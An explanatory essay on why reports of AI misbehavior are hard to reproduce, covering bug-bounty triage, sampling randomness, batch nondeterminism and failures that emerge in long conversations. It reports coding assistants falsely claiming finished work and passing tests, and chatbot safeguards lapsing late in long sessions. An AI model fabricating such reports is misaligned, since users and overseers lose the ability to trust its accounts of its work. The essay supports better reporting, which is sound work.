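# Reproducibility as a Barrier to Reporting AI Misbehavior

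## How a report of AI misbehavior is filed and checked

Companies that build AI models learn about some of their models' failures from outsiders, such as customers, security researchers and other chatbot users. A flaw report is a message telling a developer or a third party that an AI system behaves in a way that breaks a stated or implied policy. Before acting on a report, developers usually try to reproduce the failure themselves, and many reporting programs reject reports of failures their staff cannot reproduce. This practice comes from software security and suits AI models less well. A model's output is partly random and depends on the whole conversation so far, so a failure that one person saw may not recur when someone else types the same request. The difficulty affects reports of misbehavior in particular, meaning conduct by a model that its developer did not intend and that could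 harm or deceive someone.

A common complaint about coding assistants is that they claim work they did not do. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) lies about doing work*, Joseph_Gonzales asked on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, whether anyone else had seen the assistant write no code and produce only a report that the project was ready. The person who replied sent him to a separate bug report form and asked for a request ID, with privacy mode off, so that the company could investigate. In *Antigravity bug*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that the assistant had written no files and run no real tests, even though its summary listed a feature as finished and verified and a second document contained what looked like test output.

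Suppose such a user sends the developer a screenshot of the false claim and the text of the request. The triager, who first reviews incoming reports, enters the request ten times, and each time the assistant does the work and describes it correctly. The triager cannot tell from these runs whether the user misread the screen, whether the user made the story up, whether the failure is real but rare, or whether it depends on something outside the screenshot, such as the forty messages that came before.

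Knowing how these products work makes it easier to see what the triager lacks. Each is built around a model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier messages and files. It often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the business deploying the model, who often hide it from the user.

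An agent is a model connected to tools. The model writes a command, software runs it, the result goes into the model's context, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The model writes its closing summary token by token, just as it writes commands, and nothing in that process forces the summary to match the files on disk. A screenshot of the summary leaves out nearly all of the context that led to it.

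### The path of a report

Whoever notices the failure has to find somewhere to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke with did not know of the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the same model may be offered through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The triager in the example may therefore unknowingly be testing a different version from the one the user had.

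Triage is the first review, in which someone accepts the report, sends it back with questions or closes it. Companies often hire a platform to triage reports for their bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. At Intigriti, one such platform, staff try to reproduce the problem and check that it falls within the program's scope, then forward the report or close it, according to *Submission states & close reasons*. The client's engineers may check again. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a security engineer on rotation validates each report that the HackerOne platform passes on, scores its severity and copies it into GitLab's own tracker. OpenAI's own bug bounty teams triage reports for the safety program that OpenAI (2026) announced in March.

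Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* places reports that staff could not reproduce in the rejected category, along with reports about things outside the program's scope. A platform engineer who confirms that a report is valid and new marks it "Triaged", and the client can then accept it. A reproducible problem can count as accepted, under the label "Informational", even if the client does not intend to fix it.

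The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates between people who find security problems and the companies responsible for them. Its *Report Validation* advises analysts to start by presuming that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it, because a little extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. Confirmation by the vendor or an independent analyst is enough to validate the report. Without it, the analyst weighs the signs for and against the report. If reproduction fails, the recipient should write back promptly, say exactly what it tried, and keep the report open while the reporter answers.

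The user with the screenshot would still have trouble. CERT/CC accepts images only to support a written description. It also views a report less favorably if the problem depends on extremely rare preconditions and the reporter gives no adequate evidence that they would occur. This makes sense for an attack that works only on a strangely configured server, but when a model fabricates results once in several hundred sessions, the rarity of the failure counts against the person who happened to see it.

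Accepted reports go to engineers, who look for the cause, make a change and test it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The document advises suppliers to share the fix with the reporter, who can check that it solves the original problem. The agencies also want developers to look for other faults of the same class.

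Reproducing a failure confirms that the report is true, lets engineers observe the failure while they search for the cause, and lets them test the fix by repeating the same steps before and after the change. A developer that cannot reproduce a failure can do none of this, even if the fault is real. In 2026 Anthropic traced complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become forgetful and repetitive to a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Its engineers had trouble reproducing the problem at first. An unrelated experiment was running only on the company's internal servers, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the builds that customers were using.

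### A habit from ordinary software

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state. A reporter who lists the steps to a crash therefore gives the vendor something close to proof, and a vendor who follows them and sees no crash has fair reason to doubt the report. Accordingly, under ISO/IEC 30111, the international standard for handling vulnerabilities, the vendor verifies a report before developing a remedy.

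The standard seems to have become more lenient about failed attempts to reproduce a bug. In the first edition, "no repro" was one of the points where a vendor could leave the process, according to *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary by the security company PlaxidityX. CERT/CC's *ISO/IEC 30111:2019 Crosswalk* gives four exits for the second edition: the report is a duplicate, the product is obsolete, the bug has no bearing on security, or the product belongs to another vendor. Failure to reproduce is not on that list. Ruiz's *ISO/IEC 30111* adds that the vendor should ask the reporter for further proof where necessary. The change was probably smaller in practice than on paper, since a vendor can still judge a report invalid after its initial investigation, and Bugcrowd's clients can still choose "Not Reproducible" from a menu.

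Software developers have never been able to reproduce every reported bug, though. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects, including the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, and from one mobile app company in Vancouver. Developers had marked 32,124 of the reports, or 17%, as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. On average, these reports stayed active about three months longer than the others.

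To learn why reproduction had failed, the researchers read and sorted 1,643 of the reports. In 45% of them, the fault had disappeared because developers had fixed a related bug. Another 24% failed because of differences in environment, such as the reporter's add-ons, hardware or network. Reporters had given too little information in 14%, and in 12% the user and the developers disagreed about what the program was supposed to do. Failures that came and went at random made up 3%. These percentages are rough because one researcher did the final sorting, and because 643 of the 1,643 reports came from the Vancouver company, which had supplied only 2% of the non-reproducible total. Still, the largest group by a wide margin consists of real faults that users had reported correctly and developers had since fixed, often without knowing which fix was responsible.

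Developers later marked only about 3% of the reports labeled non-reproducible as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues inspected 120 of these and found an actual code change behind about two thirds. The Firefox project had automated part of the process, with a message warning that a report without recent comments would be closed as non-reproducible in two weeks unless somebody changed the report. Facebook's engineers set aside a report of a serious bug because it lacked the detail they needed to reproduce the issue. The bug allowed anyone to post on other users' walls, and its finder later exposed it.

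Most of these causes also apply to AI models, and the smallest, chance, becomes more important. It explained 3% of the sorted reports but plays a part in nearly every answer a model gives under ordinary settings. Differences in environment now include the model's whole context. Silent repairs are also harder to detect. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are getting, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it.

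### Flaws and vulnerabilities

Security programs are designed to handle vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues take their definition of a vulnerability from the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which describes it as a problem in software, hardware or a service that comes from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The assistant that reports made-up test results does not fit this definition well, because there is no attacker and no break-in.

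For such cases, Cattell and colleagues propose the wider term "flaw", which covers any unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is the developer's stated purpose for the system, and scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including its known limitations. If a developer offers an assistant as a tool that writes and tests code, invented test results are a flaw. The definition is weak because it depends on what the developer has chosen to write down. Cattell and colleagues want developers to publish both intent and scope in an extended model card (a standard document describing a model), but they concede that some existing cards are too sparse for this. Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including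 implicit policies matters because few developers publish a rule against making up test results, though customers assume one.

Neither definition specifies how many bad outputs make a flaw. Cattell and colleagues assume that models make mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to anyone, but a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. They separate one-off errors, which fall within a model's expected error rate, from systematic errors, which come from biases in its data. They also allow for incidents so unacceptable to the developer that a single one counts as a flaw. It is debatable which of these categories a fabricated test report belongs to, and a triager with one screenshot cannot tell whether it shows a stray error or part of a pattern.

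Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure in which a reporter may submit a single sample together with the output the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the sample supports the claim and then whether the behavior violates the model card. It may reject a report on statistical grounds or ask for more data, but the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can request the vendor's own data. Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not be the only judge of a report, especially where nobody else can verify it.

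### What counts as reproducing a failure

A program that asks for a "reproducible" failure could mean several things. Exact replay means getting the identical output from the identical input. Behavioral reproduction means getting the same kind of misbehavior again, even if the wording differs. Confirming a failure rate means running many trials under stated conditions and calculating the share, usually written *p*, in which the misbehavior appears.

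These distinctions don't matter for a bug that crashes a program every time, because the crash replays exactly, each replay is an instance of the same behavior, and *p* is 1. With a language model, the misbehavior may not recur on every run, and when it does, the output may differ. The assistant might claim on Monday that "all 14 tests pass" and on Tuesday that it has "checked the export function", having run nothing on either day. That is behavioral reproduction without exact replay, and someone must decide in advance what counts as the same misbehavior. A strict triager might count only runs with an invented test log. A more lenient one would count any claim of work that the assistant had not done, and would find more failures in the same runs.

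The kind of reproduction a developer needs depends on what the developer wants to know. One behavioral reproduction is enough to confirm that the assistant can fabricate results, although a run of failed attempts to reproduce the behavior does not show that it cannot. Engineers looking for the cause would get the most from an exact replay, because they could change one part of the context at a time and see when the false claim disappears. A requirement that a failure occur in some minimum share of attempts, such as the 50% that OpenAI sets for attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent, sets a minimum for *p*. Any serious test of a fix also has to measure *p*. If the assistant invented its results in one session out of fifty before a change, ten clean sessions afterwards would be the most likely outcome even if the change had done nothing.

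## Why the same prompt can produce different behavior

Two people can type the same request into a coding assistant, and one gets working code while the other gets invented test results. The assistant generates each answer as a sequence of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and software normally chooses each token partly at random. Outputs can still vary somewhat with the randomness turned off, because the arithmetic behind the choices changes slightly with the number of other requests on the server. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different command, which may change everything that follows.

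### How software picks the next token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step of generation. The model processes the context and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so software converts them into probabilities with a function known as softmax:

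$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software then lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, generates a number there, and takes the token whose segment contains that number.

Sampling, the random choice of each token, uses numbers from a pseudo-random number generator. This is an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly if it starts from the same value, called a seed. In principle, someone with the same token probabilities and the same seed would therefore get the same tokens.

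Suppose a coding assistant has just finished editing a file and only two next tokens are plausible. One has a probability of 98% and begins a command that runs the tests. The other has a probability of 2% and begins a summary claiming that the tests passed. At a temperature of 1, the odds are 49 to 1 in favor of running the tests. The formula raises these odds to the power 1/*T*, so at a temperature of 0.5 they become 49 squared, or 2,401 to 1.

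| Temperature | Chance of the rarer token | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 260 |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 2,400 |
| 0 | 0% | never |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. A triager may sensibly lower the temperature because steadier outputs are easier to compare. But if the user had a temperature of 1 and the triager tests at 0.5, the triager needs nearly fifty times as many attempts to expect the same number of false summaries. With these two probabilities, a triager testing at zero will never see the false summary.

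Another common setting, top-p, can remove the rarer token. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, and discards the others. If that total is 95%, the token with a 98% probability is the only one kept, so the false summary cannot occur even at a temperature of 1. A reporter who omits these settings leaves out information that can determine whether the failure is possible.

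Outsiders often can't control the sampling settings. Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 through its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) to omit temperature, top-p and a similar setting called top-k, and some values return an error. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the removal of these settings among the changes in the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, requested a temperature of zero on every call. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the setting, but the gateway accepted the calls anyway. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. A tester can therefore believe the randomness is off while the software is still sampling. But a triager who uses the same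 public product as the customer, with no temperature setting to change, is less likely to test at the wrong temperature by accident.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with three-digit arithmetic. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

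A model's scores depend on very large numbers of such sums, which run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). The order of additions changes when the amount of work changes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

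Servers gain speed by processing many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each request needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If only one request is waiting, the software splits it between two processing units. One unit computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the software adds the two results. If four requests are waiting, both units can stay busy without splitting, so each unit takes whole requests and adds the four numbers in sequence. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make their results differ in the last digits.

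The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. A user controls only one of those requests, so the result varies for no reason the user can see.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different setup, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding picks the more probable token, however small its lead, so the two runs continue from different contexts.

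Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The difference is harmless here, but it means that a model can produce rare continuations even with sampling switched off. Someone trying to reproduce the "New York City" version would have needed about 125 attempts on average.

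The lab then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The lab measured the slowdown in a separate test, using the smaller model Qwen-3-8B on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. Later accounts sometimes mix up the two tests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), for instance, attributes the 1,000 identical runs to the smaller model and reports a 61.5% loss of throughput, the amount of output per second. Going from 26 to 42 seconds makes the job take 61.5% longer, which reduces throughput by about 38%.

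The effect can change the substance of an answer as well as its wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When one reasoning model ran in a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to a set of math problems diverged at some point between setups. On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, equivalent to almost three problems. With a more precise 32-bit format, only 2.2% of its answers to the first set diverged, but that format doubles memory use and running time.

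Still, batch effects alone probably explain few rare failures. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each question 50 times in batches with different other prompts and recorded how the token probabilities changed. Across four models and four kinds of chip, probabilities between about 10% and 90% shifted noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly moved. This follows from the softmax formula. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability, *p*, by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. Raising the score by 0.1 takes a 50% token to about 52.5%, but a 2% token only to about 2.2%.

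For the 2% token to win under greedy decoding, rounding would have to close a gap of about 3.9 between the two tokens' scores (the natural logarithm of 49). Only around 1% of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues tracked moved by as much as 5 percentage points, and at even odds, changing the gap by just 0.2 moves a probability that far. So if a failure starts with an unlikely token, the cause is nearly always sampling, and a triager who tests at temperature zero will miss it. Rounding can trigger a failure directly if the failure starts from a near tie, or indirectly if an early near tie leads to a context in which the misbehavior is much more likely.

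### Servers built to give repeatable answers

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, now have modes that are meant to remove batch effects. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set out what such a mode would have to guarantee. For a fixed model and a fixed setup, take any two requests that have the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator. The server must give them identical scores, down to the last bit, and identical tokens at every position that both requests reach. It must do so whatever other work it is handling. This definition doesn't require a temperature of zero, since a server can sample at random and still repeat itself.

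The existing modes meet this standard only in part. Qin and colleagues varied the batch and three other things that servers change to save time:

- whether the server processes a prompt in one piece or several
- whether it computes a given position while reading text or while writing it
- whether it reuses stored work from earlier requests

Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations on Llama 3.1 8B. Three matched in every comparison, while the fourth, a version of SGLang's mode, matched in 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every category. One version of vLLM's mode matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 that split the prompt differently. These tests are stricter than a reporter would need, because scores can differ in their last bits without changing the chosen token. Qin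 and colleagues' own server, whose design they checked with formal proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Speed is the main obstacle to using such modes for everyone. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server handling 11 requests at once generated 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with the same general approach.

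Researchers have found more efficient methods. The system that Gond and colleagues built generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size and backs up whenever the two results differ. It checks only requests that require determinism, and more than half of requests never require it to back up. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch up to the same size with dummy entries, so that the order of additions stays constant. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, although it wastes most of its computation when few requests are active. Qin and colleagues generate tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes. A developer could afford any of these methods for internal testing, but running a whole consumer service this way would cost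 much more.

### How one token becomes a different action

Gond and colleagues also measured how quickly two runs diverge after they first differ. They generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no further stretch in common. In a chat, the second version may say the same thing in other words, but an agent's tokens include the commands it runs, and a small difference in a command can have large effects.

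Hydari and Iqbal write an agent's cycle of commands and results in symbols. At round *r* the agent has a state,

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathrm{Tools}_r, E_r)$$

which consists of the user's goal *G*, the conversation so far *C*, stored or retrieved material *M*, the available tools, and the environment *E*, such as files, databases and the clock. In each round the model generates an output *Y* from this state, the software carries out the action *A* that the output contains, and the resulting observation *O* goes into the next state:

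$$S_r \rightarrow Y_r \rightarrow A_r \rightarrow O_r \rightarrow S_{r+1}$$

"Reproducibility as a Barrier to Reporting AI Misbehavior" gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. With invented scores and a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of denying the request. About one customer in fifty would therefore be denied by an agent that never looked at the order. In other runs, the agent may check the order and find that the customer is owed the money. If the denied customer complains and a triager repeats the request a few times, the triager will most likely see a reasonable lookup, followed by a conversation that has little in common with the customer's.

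The coding assistant can go wrong in the same way. If the software draws the token that begins the summary, the test command never runs, and no test results enter the context. The model then continues from a sentence that already claims success, and the best-fitting continuation is more detail about that success. The user sees a full and confident report, even though chance may have determined only a single token near the start.

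Long outputs also make it unlikely that two sampled runs will match throughout. If two runs each face 100 choices as lopsided as the one between 98% and 2%, they have about a 96% chance of picking the same token at any one choice, but under a 2% chance of agreeing on all 100. A triager who waits for the user's exact transcript to appear again will almost certainly never see it, even where the same kind of misbehavior would recur fairly often.

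Hydari and Iqbal say variation can enter at several layers, and token choice is only one of them. The table shows how their scheme applies to the coding assistant.

| Layer | How two runs might come to differ | What an exact replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice | The random draw begins a summary in one run and a test command in the other | The same model, context, settings and random-number state |
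| Model serving | A different batch size changes the scores slightly | Control over batching, hardware and numerical routines |
| Context | A search of the project returns different files | The exact text that reached the model |
| Parsing and control | A badly formed command triggers a retry in one run | The same rules, software version and timing |
| Tools and environment | An outside server times out in one run | Recorded tool results or a frozen copy of the environment |

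They add a final layer for the consequences, such as a wrong refund or a faulty code change, which no technical setting controls directly. A seed addresses only the first row. It cannot keep a web page from changing or a database from gaining an entry. If the assistant's tests call an outside service that was down on Monday, a replay on Tuesday puts different text into the context, which changes the model's probabilities.

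### What a reporter would gain from determinism

If a company ran its whole service deterministically and saved each request with its seed, it could replay a reported case exactly. Hydari and Iqbal reason that the same context produces the same probabilities, and the same state of the random-number generator produces the same draw, so both runs choose the same token. They then begin the next step with the same context, and this repeats until the output ends. For an agent, the company would also have to save the tool results.

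A user with a screenshot of invented test results would benefit greatly, because the company could look up the request and confirm the failure in one run, without having to trust the screenshot or wait for the failure to happen again by chance. Engineers would also have an exact replay, which helps most when looking for the cause.

The company would need to have served the original request deterministically, though. Turning the mode on after a complaint arrives would give the triager a repeatable output, but it might not be the one the user saw, because nobody recorded the batch that the user's request ran in. Gond and colleagues suggest that cost may be why companies use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. Their own method saves money by not making ordinary traffic deterministic, but customers' failures happen in that traffic. If the company had logged the seed,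 a short answer might still come out the same, since most runs in the paper's test matched for hundreds of tokens, but a long agent session probably would not.

An exact replay also doesn't show how often a failure occurs. A hundred replays with the same seed produce the same output a hundred times, so estimating the failure rate requires changing the seed on every run. Replay isn't a simple test of a fix either, because retraining changes the model's scores and the old seed may then select different tokens. If the false claim is gone, retraining may have made it less likely, or the same random draw may just have selected a different token.

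Rewording causes a similar problem. Determinism guarantees the same output only for the exact same input, and a prompt that differs by a comma is a different input with slightly different scores. A triager who retypes a request from a screenshot and changes a word may get correct behavior every time from a fully deterministic server, while the user's original wording would fail every time. Deterministic serving could make such a case more misleading, because ten identical good results look like strong evidence but contain no more information than one.

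Only the company that runs the servers can control batching and hardware, which is a further obstacle for outside reporters. Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatable output only on the same hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs. APIs have usually offered a seed at most. OpenAI introduced one in November 2023 and promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. Responses also carried a "system fingerprint", a code that developers could compare to see whether OpenAI had changed its systems between two requests.

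OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page whose model list runs up to GPT-5.4, now marks that setting, the seed, as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. The page describes the feature as a best effort without a guarantee. According to *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the seed works only through this older interface and not through the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects. When a developer asked in another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, what would replace it, the reply was that a seed is of little use when the model's predictions themselves vary from run to run. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, documents the seed as a preview feature and warns that allowing longer outputs generally makes them less repeatable.

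*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, attributes differences between identical calls at temperature zero to batching, silent model updates and replaced numerical routines. To work around this, the researchers ran the methods they were comparing on the same day, fixed the model version where the provider allowed it, and sampled each episode three times. They also repeated the work with a model whose weights are public, which they could run without depending on a provider. A customer who catches a closed commercial model inventing test results cannot run that model independently, because only the developer has the weights.

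## Failures that appear only after long conversations or agent sessions

A model's earlier answers stay in its context, so a wrong guess in the third reply is still there at the thirtieth, and the model may keep building on it. The user's messages also depend on those answers, because people correct mistakes, accept suggestions and lose patience. Someone who restarts from the first message may therefore never reach the point where the failure occurred.

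### A forty-turn example

Imagine that the coding assistant invents test results only in one kind of session. An early edit broke something, several repairs failed, and the user keeps asking whether the feature is ready. The session has 40 turns, and at each one there is a 90% chance that a new run stays on the path toward that situation. The chance of staying on it for all 40 turns is

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$$

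or about 1.5%. If the assistant invents results half the time once it gets there, a triager who reruns the whole session will see the failure in about 0.7% of attempts. A triager who restores the saved transcript just before the false claim, and generates only the next reply, will see it in half of them.

The result depends heavily on how likely each turn is to stay on the path.

| Chance of staying on the path at each turn | Full reruns that reach the end state | Full reruns that show the failure |
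|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | about 1 in 3 |
| 95% | 13% | about 1 in 16 |
| 90% | 1.5% | about 1 in 135 |
| 80% | 0.01% | about 1 in 15,000 |

These numbers are invented. In real sessions, many turns make no difference to the outcome, and a run that leaves the path may return to it or reach a similar situation by another route, so the failure may be easier to reach than the table implies. The 50% rate applies only to sessions that have already gone wrong in this way, while the 0.7% rate is closer to what users who open with the same request would experience.

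Resending the user's 40 messages in order does not solve the problem. If the assistant's fifth reply is different this time, the sixth message may be an answer to a question the assistant never asked or a complaint about an error it did not make.

### Bing's turn limit

Microsoft ran into failures of this kind in February 2023, when it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, had found his encounter with it so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterward. Microsoft said problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". One of the two causes it named was that very long sessions can confuse the model.

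Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Its post announcing the limit, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* said that the company's internal testing would not typically have found such "long and intricate" sessions. Microsoft then raised the limit in steps, reaching 30 turns per conversation by June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

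A triager who opened a new window and typed in one of Roose's questions would have been on the first turn, well short of the conversation length at which Microsoft had seen problems. While the limit was five turns, outside users could not reach a fifteenth question in one session, so they could no longer demonstrate the behavior even if the model had not changed.

### Measuring the effect of conversation length

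Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much worse language models perform a task when users explain it bit by bit. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, and cut each into pieces. In one math problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction 10 times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

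Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received the original all at once. They kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main reason for the drop. Performance dropped even with two turns.

Most of the decline came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's score near the top of its 10 runs (the 90th percentile) with its score near the bottom (the 10th). The top score fell by only 16% in the multi-turn format, but the gap between top and bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Setting the temperature to zero shrank GPT-4o's gap to under 3 points when it got the full instruction at once, but gaps of around 30 points remained in multi-turn conversations,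 even with the simulated user also at zero. The slight variations that remain at temperature zero have more chances to change the outcome when every reply feeds into the next.

A good bug report for ordinary software lists the fewest steps that still cause the problem. But a triager who condenses a long chat into one clear request is testing the model in the format where Laban and colleagues found models most accurate and consistent, so the condensing itself may make the failure disappear.

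These experiments measured wrong answers rather than deception, and the users were simulated. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation that the models are unreliable, and instead attributes the failures to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. If this is right, a developer might classify some of these failures as misunderstandings instead of flaws, but the triager would still need the conversation to see them.

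Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found drops of 14 to 22 points out of 100. To test whether the model's own earlier replies were responsible, they selected 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages and let the model regenerate the rest. Among the 157 conversations where the final answer was simply right or wrong, at least one of these replacements turned a failure into a success in 76 (48%).

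Some of those reversals were luck, because regenerating a conversation can change its outcome without any edit, and the researchers had several tries at each one. As a control, they compared 219 edited replays of one small model with replays that kept the original reply. The edit improved the result in 57 cases, made it worse in 35 and changed nothing in 127. They also ran 60 of the strongest edits three times each, and even at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

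Still, individual replies clearly matter. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to how much replacing it changed the result, so a reporter who sends only the last few messages may well leave out the reply that caused the failure.

Some models perform about as well or better in longer conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every condition. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. A triager therefore has to test with and without the long history before concluding that it explains a failure.

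### Safeguards in long conversations

The studies so far concern the quality of answers, but OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with safety. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described ChatGPT's safeguards as more reliable in common, short exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. A triager who enters only the user's final message would probably see the hotline referral.

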